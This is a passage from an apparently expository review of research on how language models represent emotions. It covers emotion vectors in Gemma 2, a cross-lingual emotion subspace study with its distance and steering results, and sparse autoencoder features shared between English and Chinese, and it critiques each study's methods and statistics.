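In the map from 2B base to 27B base, the correct emotion ranked first every time. Hollowell then fitted maps in one direction for all fifteen pairs of models, and only one of the 2,565 predictions missed. Mapping in the other direction added one more miss.

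A typical prediction is about 14 degrees away from its target, while the real vectors for afraid and scared in the 27B base model are only about 9 degrees apart. The prediction for afraid can still be closest to the real vector for afraid, because its error can lie mostly in directions that don't separate the two emotions.

Near-synonyms also make the test easier in one way, because a map fitted on scared can more easily predict afraid. Hollowell therefore also held out whole clusters, so that the map had to predict, for example, the entire fear cluster from the other emotions, and every emotion still came first.

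Valence and arousal alone can't explain the result either. After he removed PC1 and PC2 from both models, 96.5 percent of the emotions still ranked first. With only those two components, the right emotion had a median rank of 17. This is the best evidence so far that models share finer distinctions than pleasant versus unpleasant, which Jeong's correlations couldn't establish.

The two models do read the same stories, however. Hollowell also built the two sets of vectors from different halves of the corpus, and did the same within single models for comparison. The table gives the share of held-out emotions that came first:

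| Stories behind the two sets of vectors | Within one model | Between two models |
|---|---|---|
| The same stories | (identical vectors) | .99 to 1.00 |
| Two random halves | .95 to .97 | .92 to .97 |
| Halves with different topics | .88 to .92 | .87 to .92 |

Using two models instead of one barely lowers the score in either of the lower rows, whereas changing the stories lowers it noticeably. Some of that drop comes from having half as many stories, but the last two rows use equal amounts of text and still differ. So the texts are the main limit on the match. As mentioned earlier, a plain word count does about as well as the maps when the topics differ, so the shared distinctions may just be differences in wording.

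### Larger models spread the variance more widely

PC1's share of the variance fell as model size increased, although Hollowell had predicted a modest rise. It dropped from 31.6 to 26.7 percent in the base models and from 31.9 to 27.3 percent in the tuned ones. Both drops are more than four times the one-point threshold.

PC1 still measures valence about equally well in all six models, with correlations with human ratings between .71 and .78. Its share of the variance can fall simply because the emotions differ more in other ways.

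The participation ratio summarises this spread. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the components' shares, it is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The ratio is 4 when four components each hold a quarter of the variance, and 1 when a single component holds all of it. In the base models, the ratio rises from 6.9 at 2B to 8.4 at 27B, as if the variance were spread over one and a half more directions. Jeong's finding that cosines between emotions vary less in larger models may reflect the same trend.

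It is unclear what the extra directions represent. If they carried finer distinctions between emotions, the larger models should be better at telling emotions apart. Hollowell tested this in an analysis that was not preregistered, assigning each new story to the nearest of the 171 emotion averages. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less from 2B to 27B. Zhang and Zhong's probes did improve with size in other model families, but those probes were trained classifiers that distinguished seven categories.

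The drop in PC1's share is about 39 standard errors from zero, but the standard error covers only the uncertainty from sampling the stories. There is one model of each size and type, and nobody knows how much the share would vary if Google trained the same model again. The share also depends on the layer. In the 27B base model, it peaks at 43 percent at layer 10 and falls to about 27 percent around layer 31, a bigger change than the one between sizes.

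### Arousal depends on the layer and the list of emotions

In the base models, PC2's correlation with arousal rises from .50 at 2B to .67 at 27B. In the tuned models it rises from .36 to .58. Both increases exceed the threshold of .15, but neither is significant on the test Hollowell had also registered. The difference in z for the base models is .26, with a standard error of .22 (p = .24). For the tuned models, p = .20.

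That test is too conservative because it treats the two correlations as if they came from different sets of emotions. When Hollowell resampled the 45 rated emotions and used the same sample for both models, the increase in the base models appeared highly significant (p ≈ .00001).

But the rise from 2B to 27B nearly disappears in the base models when the 2B model is measured one layer later. Two thirds of its 26 layers is 17.33, which he rounded down to 17, and he had registered layer 18 as a check on that rounding. At layer 18, the 2B base model's correlation is .66 instead of .50, so the rise shrinks from .17 to .01. In the tuned models it shrinks from .22 to .12, which is also below the threshold. The tiny p-value showed that the increase held across the 45 emotions at the chosen layers, but it didn't test whether the increase depended on the choice of layer.

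The models seem to differ mainly in which component carries arousal. When Hollowell predicted the arousal ratings from PC2 and PC3 together, the correlation was nearly the same in all six models (.73 to .75). Adding PC3 to PC2 raised the correlation by .23 in the 2B base model, compared with .08 in the 27B base model. Larger models therefore put more of the information about arousal on PC2, but they don't appear to hold more of it in the two components combined.

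Which component tracks arousal can also depend on the list of emotions. Fitting the components to only the 45 rated emotions put arousal on PC3 in all six models, with correlations of .67 to .77. But when the list was resampled, arousal returned to PC2 about 25 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the model.

The length of the emotion list explains an apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues, who used 27 emotions and found no single component for arousal in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. In the earlier replication, Hollowell refitted the components for the 27B base model on random sets of 27 emotions. Arousal was no longer on PC2 in about two thirds of the sets, and its median correlation with PC2 fell to .43. A study with a short list could therefore report no arousal axis in a model where a study with 171 emotions finds one.

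Even with the full list, the results depend on the layer. Hollowell fixed the sign of PC2 at every layer of the 27B base model by requiring emotions like furious and ecstatic to score positive and emotions like calm to score negative. PC2's correlation with arousal was −.28 at layer 10, .47 at layer 17 and −.41 at layer 26. It stayed positive from layer 27 and peaked at .74 at layer 38. Valence was much steadier, rising from around .5 in the early layers to .75 at layer 34.

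### The 27B models settle later

The arrangement of emotions reaches its later form about a quarter of the way through the 2B and 9B models, and exactly halfway through the 27B models. Hollowell looked for the first layer where the similarity table's agreement with the one at two thirds depth reaches .97 and stays at or above that level for three layers. This is layer 7 in the 2B models, layer 9 or 10 in the 9B models, and layer 23 in both 27B models.

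He also tested at which layer an emotion vector starts to give its own word a high score. The last step in a language model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, and the same calculation works on an emotion vector from any layer. In the 2B and 9B models, the typical emotion word ranks in the top few thousand of 256,000 tokens after the first layer. In the 27B models, its rank starts no better than chance and enters the top 10,000 at layer 23.

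The calculation is designed for the end of the network, and earlier layers may represent the same emotion in directions that the final matrix can't decode. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the 27B models only compute the emotion halfway through. The match with layer 23 also depends on the cutoff, since the typical emotion word doesn't enter the top 1,000 until layer 29.

### What instruction tuning changes

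Hollowell predicted that tuning would raise both correlations with human ratings. These are the changes from each base model to its tuned version:

| Measure | 2B | 9B | 27B | Average | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 with valence | +.05 | +.06 | +.05 | +.06 | .15 |
| PC2 with arousal | −.14 | −.02 | −.09 | −.08 | .15 |
| PC1's share (points) | +0.27 | −0.69 | +0.54 | +0.04 | 1.0 |
| PC2's share (points) | −0.09 | −0.36 | −0.53 | −0.32 | 1.0 |

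At the analysis layer, every registered measure with a threshold stayed below it. This fills a gap in the Claude study, which did not extract separate vectors from the base model. The Gemma 2 base models already have the arrangement before instruction tuning, which is consistent with Jeong's result that base and tuned versions agree closely in five families.

Staying under the threshold doesn't mean that tuning has no effect. The threshold of .15 allows for the noise in comparing correlations from two separate sets of emotions, but here both models are scored on the same 45. If a human rating is a poor fit for an emotion, it lowers both correlations by a similar amount and hardly affects the difference between them. When Hollowell took this into account, the 95 percent interval for the average change was +.03 to +.09 for valence and −.13 to −.04 for arousal. Neither includes zero, so tuning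 probably does bring PC1 slightly closer to human valence ratings and move PC2 slightly away from arousal ratings. The intervals also exclude changes as large as .15, which is better evidence that the effects are small than the bare fact that they missed the threshold. (This analysis was not registered.)

PC2 and PC3 together predict arousal about equally well before and after tuning, so some of the arousal information has probably moved to PC3. The drop in arousal therefore needn't mean that tuned models represent it less well.

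One registered measure, which covers the later layers as a group, did exceed its threshold. From the middle of the network to the end, the similarity tables of the tuned 27B model stay more alike than those of its base version. Hollowell traced the whole difference to the base model's last layer, where the arrangement differs from that of the layers before it. Leaving out that layer removes the effect. The last layer differed again in two fresh extractions, so this isn't an accident of one run, but the cause is unknown.

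Tuning also moves some emotions more than others. Hollowell aligned each base model's PC1–PC2 map with its tuned version's and measured the distance between each emotion's two positions. At every size, regretful was among the five emotions that moved furthest, guilty among the top six and remorseful among the top thirteen. At 27B, vindictive, vengeful and spiteful moved even further. The full rankings at 2B and 27B correlate at .81, which would be unlikely if the movements were only noise.

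Hollowell tested whether instruction tuning moves emotions about one's own conduct further than others, as it might because assistants apologise so often. He looked at seven such emotions, including ashamed, embarrassed and proud, and found no detectable effect after allowing for factors such as arousal, though with only seven emotions he couldn't rule out a large one. The measure also covers just two components, which hold 40 to 45 percent of the variance, so it would miss an emotion that moved a long way in the others. It also doesn't capture how strongly each vector activates, which tuning can change separately.

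### One family and one set of stories

These six models are not independent cases. Each tuned model started from its base model's weights, and all six share a tokenizer and pretraining data. Google also trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation from a larger model, but trained the 27B model from scratch. Hollowell acknowledges that the 27B models may settle later because of this difference in training rather than their size. The difference could also explain PC1's smaller share in the 27B models, although that share also falls from the 2B to the 9B models, which were both distilled.

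Even models within the Gemma family can behave differently. In *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found that PC1 tracks valence early in Gemma 4 E4B and then stops. In all six Gemma 2 models, PC1 still tracks valence two thirds of the way through.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the stories in English. Hollowell warns in *Gemma Emotion Vectors*, the page for the released 27B vectors, that they capture emotion as Claude writes it in short fiction. In the earlier replication, Hollowell tried to show that the arrangement also holds for other text. He measured how strongly each vector activated on every token of 723 documents from public web and chat collections. Pairs of similar vectors also tended to activate together (r = .91). But vectors that point in nearly the same direction will activate together on almost any text, so this correlation is weaker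 support than it appears.

Hollowell proposes repeating the whole comparison in a second family whose sizes were all trained the same way, and fitting maps between that family and Gemma 2. Some of the models would also read stories by a different writer, so that if a map failed, researchers could tell whether the new family or the new stories were responsible.

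## One emotion subspace tested on texts in several languages

Most of the comparisons so far used English text, so they can't show whether a model arranges emotions the same way in German or Hindi. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, looked for a subspace, or small set of directions, that captures emotion in synthetic English sentences. They then tested whether human-written texts in several languages fit the same subspace. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2, each in a base and a tuned version, and Ministral 8B, which has no base version.

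The paper describes the subspace as universal and also makes a narrower claim, which is the one its results support. On average, an emotion's activations point in a similar direction in every dataset, but the distances between emotions often change. The similarity in direction may be mostly due to something other than emotion.

### Building the subspace

The same three researchers created the synthetic texts for *Reading with Intent* (2025) by rewriting neutral passages to express eleven emotions. The new study reports results for nine categories: anger, disgust, envy, excitement, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. For each text, the team averaged a model's activations over all the tokens. They then subtracted the overall average and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the same axes as principal component analysis when the data is centred.

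Hollowell ran his component analysis on 171 emotion averages, in which differences in topic had mostly cancelled out. Reichman and colleagues ran theirs on individual texts, which still differ in topic, length and style. They assumed emotion would be the main systematic difference. The rewriting keeps topic from being confused with emotion, but topic could still dominate some of the leading components.

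The emotions fall in a similar order in all five models. Their ranking along PC1 in base Llama correlates at .73 to .76 with their ranking in the other four, and the correlations are slightly higher for PC2 and PC3 (.77 to .86). Tuned Llama is no closer to base Llama on PC1 than OLMo 2 or Ministral is, although Jeong found a correlation of .95 between the similarity tables of the same two Llama models. A ranking of only nine emotions is noisy, and if the team always chose the sign of a component that fits best, even unrelated rankings would correlate at nearly .3 on average. The team interprets PC1 as valence because happiness and excitement lie opposite anger and fear, but did not compare it with human ratings.

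### Six languages, mostly in different genres

The results cover nine sets of texts from eight human-written datasets, because one dataset, EmoEvent, has an English and a Spanish part. Four sets are in English: Reddit comments, news headlines and two collections of tweets. The others are Spanish tweets, German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Hindi short stories, Italian YouTube and Facebook comments, and French journalism and encyclopedia articles for children.

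That makes six languages, or five besides English. The abstract of *Emotions Where Art Thou* and its listing on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR both give the total as five.

Nearly every language is tested on a different genre of text, so a poor result for German could be due to the language or to the age of the plays. EmoEvent is the only dataset with the same kind of text in two languages, and its results for English and Spanish hardly differ. In base Llama, for example, a probe identifies the emotion in 55 percent of the English tweets and 50 percent of the Spanish ones.

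### Do the directions agree?

For each emotion, Reichman and colleagues averaged the activations on all texts with that label to get a centroid. They then computed the cosine similarity between the centroid from the human texts and the one from the synthetic sentences. Averaged over layers, the similarity is .84 in base Llama and .93 in tuned Llama, .86 and .90 in the two versions of OLMo 2, and .92 in Ministral. They report that it is also high when they break it down by dataset.

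Anisotropy, meaning here a component that the model's activations share on all texts, could account for these high cosines. The team describes subtracting the average before the decomposition but doesn't mention doing so before taking the cosines, so every centroid may still contain that component.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that all activation vectors have the same length and that the average cosine between two unrelated texts is a. The cosine between the averages of two separate groups of n texts is then about

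na / (1 + (n − 1)a)

Jeong measured an a of .64 in base Llama 3.1 8B, using neutral sentences. With that value, the formula gives .95 for groups of only ten texts, so two random groups of ten sentences with no emotion in common would match better than the same emotion does across these datasets. The .64 is only a rough guide, because Jeong read just the last token at a single layer, and differences of language and genre would lower the real figure. Still, if the cosines are uncentred, a value of .93 is almost no evidence about emotion.

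Subtracting each dataset's average first would solve the problem. Comparing mismatched emotions would be another check. If the centroid for anger in the German plays were as close to synthetic happiness as to synthetic anger, the high cosines would have nothing to do with emotion.

### Do the distances agree?

The team also fitted a linear regression from one space to the other. The mean squared error ranges from .91 in tuned Llama to 1.87 in base OLMo 2, but these values are hard to judge without knowing how much the activations vary in total. A regression is also less rigid than Hollowell's maps, so a small error is weaker evidence of a shared arrangement.

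Stress is more informative, because it compares distances directly. If d is the distance between two points in one space and d′ the distance between the same points in the other, the usual formula for the main version is

stress = √( Σ(d − d′)² / Σd² )

where the sums run over all pairs of points. Stress is 0 if every distance stays the same, and .4 means that the typical error is about 40 percent of the typical distance. The average was .38 in base Llama and .46 in tuned Llama, .67 and .56 in base and tuned OLMo 2, and .45 in Ministral. (The team writes that base OLMo 2 has lower stress than the tuned version, but their table shows the reverse.) The traditional limit for an acceptable fit is .2. As Reichman and colleagues point out, that limit comes from two-dimensional maps and doesn't carry over to spaces with thousands of dimensions.

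Distortion uses ratios of distances instead of differences. The average ratio should be near 1, and the ratios should vary little from pair to pair. In some cases the distortion was so high that the team reported only the percentage of layers affected:

| Texts | Tuned Llama | Tuned OLMo 2 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit comments | 71% | 63% | 68% |
| English tweets (CARER) | 40% | 38% | 70% |
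| English headlines | – | 47% | – |
| English tweets (EmoEvent) | – | 41% | – |
| Spanish tweets (EmoEvent) | – | 41% | – |
| Hindi stories | – | 78% | 75% |
| German plays | 71% | 61% | 70% |
| Italian comments | 46% | 41% | – |
| French texts for children | – | 34% | – |

A dash means the team reported an ordinary average, usually fairly close to 1. Among the base models, only Llama had this kind of problem, in 43 percent of its layers on the Reddit comments.

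Language doesn't explain the pattern. Results are about as poor for the English Reddit comments as for the German plays, and the French texts have the fewest affected layers in tuned OLMo 2. In that model, an average of 47 percent of layers are affected for the English datasets and 51 percent for the others.

Reichman and colleagues conclude that tuned OLMo 2 represents emotions differently for each dataset, with spaces that are "essentially mutually unintelligible". This conclusion seems too strong. A ratio becomes very large when the distance it divides by is close to zero, so a few pairs of nearly identical points could produce an enormous average. This would explain why tuning OLMo 2 raised its distortion so much while lowering its stress.

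As a control, the team ran tuned Llama on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, expecting a poor match with the emotion subspace. The average distortion was 29, which they take as evidence that the good scores elsewhere reflect emotion. But in the same model, four of the nine emotional sets were so distorted that they have no average to compare with the maths result. Stress hardly separates the two kinds of text either, at .52 for the maths problems, .51 for the German plays and .60 for the English headlines. The .60 for the headlines may partly reflect a change of scale, since the distances there shrank by about half, fairly evenly.

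### How directions can agree when distances don't

High cosines and poor distances are compatible, especially if nobody has subtracted the average. Here is an invented example in which the first coordinate is the same for all text and the second depends on emotion:

| Emotion | English centroid | German centroid | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| joy | (10, 2) | (10, −1) | .96 |
| fear | (10, −1) | (10, 2) | .96 |
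| anger | (10, −2) | (10, −2) | 1.00 |

The average cosine is .97, but the emotions are arranged very differently in English and German. In English, anger lies next to fear and far from joy, while the reverse is true in German.

Reichman and colleagues describe the same tension but don't link it to centring. They say that centroids and regression capture overall alignment, while stress and distortion show that relative distances can be badly warped within the same model. The study therefore offers little evidence that the same emotions lie close together across languages. It doesn't rule this out, because the distance measures may also pick up differences unrelated to emotion. The maths problems have no emotion labels, which suggests that the team measured distances between individual texts, which would also vary with topic and style.

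### Probe accuracy

A probe that reads emotion from the subspace gives a more direct answer to a more modest question. These are the averages of the published results for each group of datasets:

| Model | Stress, English / other | Probe accuracy, English / other |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | .35 / .39 | .47 / .40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B tuned | .45 / .46 | .40 / .45 |
| OLMo 2 base | .68 / .65 | .45 / .45 |
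| OLMo 2 tuned | .52 / .60 | .47 / .45 |
| Ministral 8B | .43 / .46 | .39 / .45 |

The probes are less accurate on the other languages than on English in base Llama and slightly less accurate in tuned OLMo 2. In the other three models, they are at least as accurate on the other languages as on English. Tuned OLMo 2 has the highest average accuracy of the five models (.46 over all nine sets), even though its spaces are supposedly unintelligible.

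The team says that the probes beat chance but doesn't give the chance level, which would be .11 if the nine emotions were equally common. The probes score exactly .11 on both halves of EmoEvent in every model except base Llama, where they score .50 or better. It would be odd for the probes in the other four models to fail completely on these tweets when they do well on other texts, so a mismatch in the labels or an error in the analysis seems more likely. Without EmoEvent, average accuracy in those four models rises to between .51 and .56.

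Comparing the remaining scores with .11 may still make the probes look better than they are. If half of a dataset's texts were neutral, always answering "neutral" would score .50. It is also unclear whether each probe learned from the synthetic sentences or from the dataset it was tested on. If it learned from the test dataset, a good score would show that the subspace contains information about emotion in each language, but the probes could have learned a different arrangement of emotions for each dataset.

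### Steering in other languages

Reichman and colleagues also trained a small network, one for each target emotion, to change how a model perceives a text's emotion. At selected layers, it takes the text's position along the top 40 dimensions of the subspace, calculates a shift and adds it to the residual stream. They then prompted the model to name an emotion and counted how often its top choice was the target:

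| Model | English, before → after | Other languages, before → after | Hindi, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% → 83% | 8% → 84% | 7% → 67% |
| OLMo 2 | 11% → 91% | 11% → 86% | 11% → 66% |
| Ministral 8B | 10% → 93% | 11% → 79% | 11% → 46% |

(The Ministral figure for English corrects one entry. The published average for the EmoEvent tweets is 100 percent, but the nine results behind it average 90.)

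Every text is used to test all nine targets, but the model can have only one top choice for each text, so the average before steering can't exceed 11 percent. The low starting figures therefore don't mean the models were bad at recognising emotion.

The rise to 84 percent is less informative than it seems, because the network was trained to make the target emotion's word much more probable than the words for other emotions. A shift that makes "sad" the most likely answer could work after almost any text, regardless of its language or how the model represents its emotion. OLMo 2, for example, is about as steerable as Llama, though its emotion distances match less well across datasets. A better test would be whether the steered model also continues a German story more sadly or makes different choices, since the training doesn't target either.

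The team also reports that steering preserves a text's meaning, because the final activations change little. The network was also trained to keep this change small.

### Hindi and the German plays

Steering works least well on Hindi in all three models, although in Llama it works equally badly on the English Reddit comments. In Ministral, the network made the model choose "happy" for only 10 percent of the Hindi stories. The team suggests that the models were trained on too little Hindi.

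The team's own follow-up tests suggest another cause. A low score for one emotion in one language may only mean that the settings didn't suit it. In Llama, steering Hindi stories towards fear raised fear's share from 2 percent to only 33 percent. Doubling the margin by which the target word had to beat other emotions in training raised the share to 100 percent. Using 20 dimensions of the subspace instead of 40 raised it to 81 percent, but using 15 lowered it to 22 percent. English anger also varied, from 99 percent with 20 dimensions to 18 percent with 15.

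Hindi's results are mixed on the measures that don't involve steering. It has the most distorted layers of any dataset in tuned OLMo 2 and in Ministral. In tuned Llama, though, its average distortion is close to ideal, and its probe accuracy of .55 is above that model's average. The team chose languages that Llama 3.1 officially supports, which may put the other models at a disadvantage.

The German plays show the opposite pattern. The probe for base Llama scores .29 on them, its lowest on any dataset, and most layers are highly distorted in the three tuned models. But steering works well on them, reaching 86 to 92 percent. These results make sense if steering mostly changes which word the model outputs and the old-fashioned dialogue makes the emotion harder to detect.

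### Other evidence on shared directions

Simple sentiment provides better evidence for a shared direction. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found a steering direction for each of several languages, including English, German, Chinese, Indonesian and Javanese, and another for the languages together. In its three models, from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 families, the cosine similarity between each language's direction and the combined one, averaged over layers, ranged from .94 for Javanese in Qwen to above .99.

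The directions can be compared directly by cosine because all the directions for a model share its coordinates. The cosines are somewhat inflated, since each language presumably contributed to the combined direction. But five unrelated directions would each have a cosine of only .45 with their average, so this inflation can't explain the result. The result concerns only the distinction between positive and negative, and doesn't show whether finer distinctions between emotions are shared. It also doesn't show whether the same individual features respond in two languages, which *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) explores, or whether translated emotion words mean the same thing to speakers of each language.

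Models can also transfer the task of labelling emotions between languages. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed a model worked examples in one language and averaged the output of 20 of its attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens). They then added the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model read another language. With no examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 16.9 out of 100 on German. A vector from English examples raised the score to 44.1, and one from German examples raised it to 41.9. The vector represents the task of naming emotions rather than any particular emotion. Some of the gain may also come from the model answering in the right format, because only the first token of its answer was scored.

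The agreement between valence directions also depends on how researchers find them. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models instead of languages. They wrote one story for each of nine emotions, had a language model paraphrase each story 50 times, and took the first principal component of the nine emotions' average activations as the valence axis. The axes correlated at .995 between sizes of Qwen3 but at only .585 between model families. Three older small models (Pythia, TinyLlama and BLOOM) fell below the detection threshold.

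The families may represent valence similarly despite the loose agreement between them. Each of the nine points comes from a single story, so some other difference between the stories could easily displace valence from PC1, as may have happened in Gemma 4. A direction fitted to positive and negative examples avoids this problem, so it would also be safer for comparing languages.

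## Features and neurons shared between languages

Average directions like those Reichman and colleagues compared can be similar across languages because of something all texts have in common. A more detailed method breaks each activation into many small components and checks whether the same ones are active for an emotion in two languages. One study did this for written words in English and Chinese, and another did something similar for speech in twelve languages. Both found shared components, but neither shows that an emotion word means the same thing in two languages.

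### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. The items are directions in the activation space, called features. One public autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B has 16,384 of them, while the activations have only 3,584 coordinates. The autoencoder gives each feature a strength z, which can't be negative, and rebuilds the activation vector x as

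x ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + z₃f₃ + …

where f₁ is the direction of the first feature, and so on. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any one token. As a result, a feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as legal language or grief. Single neurons, the model's own units, more often respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder learns, and with a larger number, one feature can split into several narrower ones. So the number of features that two languages share depends partly on that choice.

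### Language-neutral middle layers

Models probably share some emotion features between languages, because multilingual models seem to process much of a text's content in a form that is partly independent of its language. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. They activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Anthropic reports that larger models share more of their features between languages.

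Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, measured how sharing changes with depth. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and extracted features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. If p is the share of a feature's active sequences that are in a given language, the feature's score is

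H = −(sum over languages of p × log p) / log 5

A feature equally active in all five languages scores 1, and a feature active in only one language scores 0. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again near the end. A model trained without English showed the same pattern, with its peak at layers 5 and 6, but models with only four layers did not.

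*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also found that sentences and their translations have the most similar neighbours in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. Since even unrelated sentences share some features, *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) compares translated English–Mandarin pairs with shuffled ones as a control. The translated pairs shared hardly more features than the shuffled ones in GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, but the difference was larger in Llama and Qwen.

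This shared content is often closest to English. Multiplying a middle layer's activations by the model's output matrix shows which words they are nearest to. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that these words were mostly English in the middle-to-upper layers of Llama 2, even for Chinese input. In BLOOM, a more multilingual model, they were a mix of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) also found a largely English-centred space, though some kinds of words did not pass through English and the models differed.

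*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) raises the main objection. It studies Llama 3.2 1B, a model in which Harrasse and colleagues also found the rise and fall in sharing. Martins and Dunn compared the model's representations of European Parliament sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the middle layer, at least 98 percent of the sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to the averages for the other two. A classifier used to distinguish about 200 languages also did nearly as well in the middle layers (an average F1 score of .88) as in the first (.91).

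Both results can be true. For example, if the first coordinate depends on the language and the second on the emotion, English joy and fear could be at (10, 2) and (10, −2), and Chinese joy and fear at (−10, 2) and (−10, −2). Each text is then closest to others in its own language, but the emotions are arranged identically in both languages. Martins and Dunn accept that their results don't rule out shared concepts. The results do rule out a middle layer that no longer distinguishes between languages, at least in this small model.

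The evidence for emotion is mixed. Radwan and colleagues computed their valence axis separately for each language and found a cosine similarity of .47 between the English and Spanish axes, but only .16 between the English and French ones. These results may reflect a fragile method more than a real difference, as may the loose agreement they found between model families.

### English and Chinese emotion words

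Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, compared features for 26 emotions in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They used word associations from a project in which people had named three words that came to mind for each cue word, which gave them an average of 290 English and 241 Chinese words per emotion. For each emotion, they kept up to ten words whose features most resembled those of the emotion word itself. They then grouped every feature that was active on any of these words into a set for that emotion, and the 26 sets together formed that language's "emotion space".

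This definition is broad. At layer 9 of Gemma, the English emotion space includes half of all the features in the autoencoder, and many of them probably respond to other properties of the words, such as their part of speech.

These are the results for the smaller autoencoders, which have 16,384 features for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama:

| Model and layer | English | Chinese | Shared | Shared by chance | Correlation |
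|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 9 | 8,249 | 7,947 | 5,662 | 4,001 | .41 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | 4,595 | 3,789 | 2,899 | 1,063 | .59 |
| Gemma, layer 31 | 2,437 | 1,252 | 754 | 186 | .37 |
| Llama, layer 7 | 10,573 | 11,723 | 7,860 | 3,783 | .56 |
| Llama, layer 15 | 7,796 | 9,628 | 5,089 | 2,291 | .44 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 3,790 | 4,799 | 1,765 | 555 | .33 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published counts. Two random sets of a and b features, drawn from N, would share a × b / N features on average. The correlation, taken across all features, is between whether a feature is in the English space and whether it is in the Chinese one.

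The 5,662 shared features at layer 9 of Gemma are about 70 percent of each language's space, but two random sets of the same sizes would share 4,001. Taking chance into account, both model families have a real overlap between English and Chinese. They differ in where it is greatest. In Gemma it peaks in the middle, as the research on multilingual models would predict, while in Llama it declines with depth. The larger autoencoders, with 131,072 features, show the same two patterns at lower values. (The paper's tables for Gemma label the larger size as 32k, but its main text and methods say 131k. With a 32k autoencoder, the overlap at layer 9 would be below chance.)

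Wu and colleagues base their main analyses on layer 9 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama, where the autoencoders distort the model's predictions least. Both layers are about a fifth of the way through their models. But *From Syntax to Emotion* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) reports that emotion-related features emerge only in the last of three phases of processing. The findings may conflict because the two papers count different things as emotion features. An early layer can respond to the word "grief" without representing that a character is grieving.

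The totals also overstate how much is shared for any one emotion, because the table counts a feature as shared even if it is active only for joy in English and only for fear in Chinese. Within a single emotion, the two languages share an average of 485 features at layer 9 of Gemma, out of about 1,280 for English and 1,350 for Chinese. This overlap may not be specific to emotion, since words for furniture might overlap as much. Comparing English joy with Chinese fear would show how much of the overlap depends on the two languages expressing the same emotion.

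### Predicting human ratings

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the features predict people's valence and arousal ratings for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. They trained decision-tree models on three sets of features: all of them, the shared ones, and those outside both emotion spaces.

The shared features predicted the ratings about as well as the full set, and significantly better than the features outside both spaces. Valence was easier to predict than arousal. These results held in both model families and with every autoencoder. The paper gives the correlations only as a bar chart, so they are hard to compare precisely with those from other studies.

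The features outside both spaces are a weak comparison. None of them was active on any of the words that defined the two spaces, so many may rarely be active on single words, and a feature that is nearly always zero can't predict much. Features in only one language's space would be a more informative comparison. Gemma's layer 9 has 2,587 features only in the English space and 2,285 only in the Chinese one. Wu and colleagues didn't test these separately, so the study doesn't show that shared features predict ratings better than language-specific ones.

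The best evidence for sharing comes from training on one language and testing on the other, which worked, though less well than training and testing on the same language. Some of the loss could arise because English and Chinese speakers rate some words differently, rather than because of the models. The test could also succeed without a feature for emotion. For example, a feature for funerals that is active in both languages would help predict low valence, because people everywhere tend to rate funerals as unpleasant.

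### Tidy maps and steering

The paper's three-dimensional maps show emotion words in neat clusters, with clear gradients of valence and arousal. The method used to make these maps was trained with the emotion labels and moves words with the same label closer together, so the neat clusters are partly a product of the method. The emotions overlap much more in the two-dimensional maps, which were made without labels.

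All three dimensions also correlate significantly with valence and arousal, but with 7,178 rated English words, a correlation of only about .05 would be significant. If training had placed the 26 clusters at random, each dimension would probably still correlate with valence at around .1, because words for the same emotion tend to be similarly pleasant.

A simple classifier that used the features directly, without a map, identified the right emotion for 68 percent of words in both languages at layer 9 of Gemma, compared with 4 percent for guessing. This is better evidence that the features separate the emotions, but the test appears to use words that Wu and colleagues had selected because each resembled its emotion word in these same features.

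They also steered both models by adding the directions of selected features, around 40 per emotion in Gemma and 4 in Llama. As the steering strength increased, a separate classifier rated the models' sentences as closer to the intended emotion. But they ran this test only in English, and for Chinese there are just three sample answers from Gemma. In one of these, steering a scientist's reaction to winning the Nobel Prize towards confusion produced loneliness instead. According to one caption, the Chinese answers used vectors from the English emotion space, but according to another, each language had its own. If the first is right, the samples are weak evidence that English features can affect emotion in Chinese text.

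### Neurons for emotional speech

*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026) studied speech, using four models that accept recordings as well as text: Audio-Flamingo-3, Kimi-Audio, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The models classified each clip as anger, fear, happiness, sadness or neutral.

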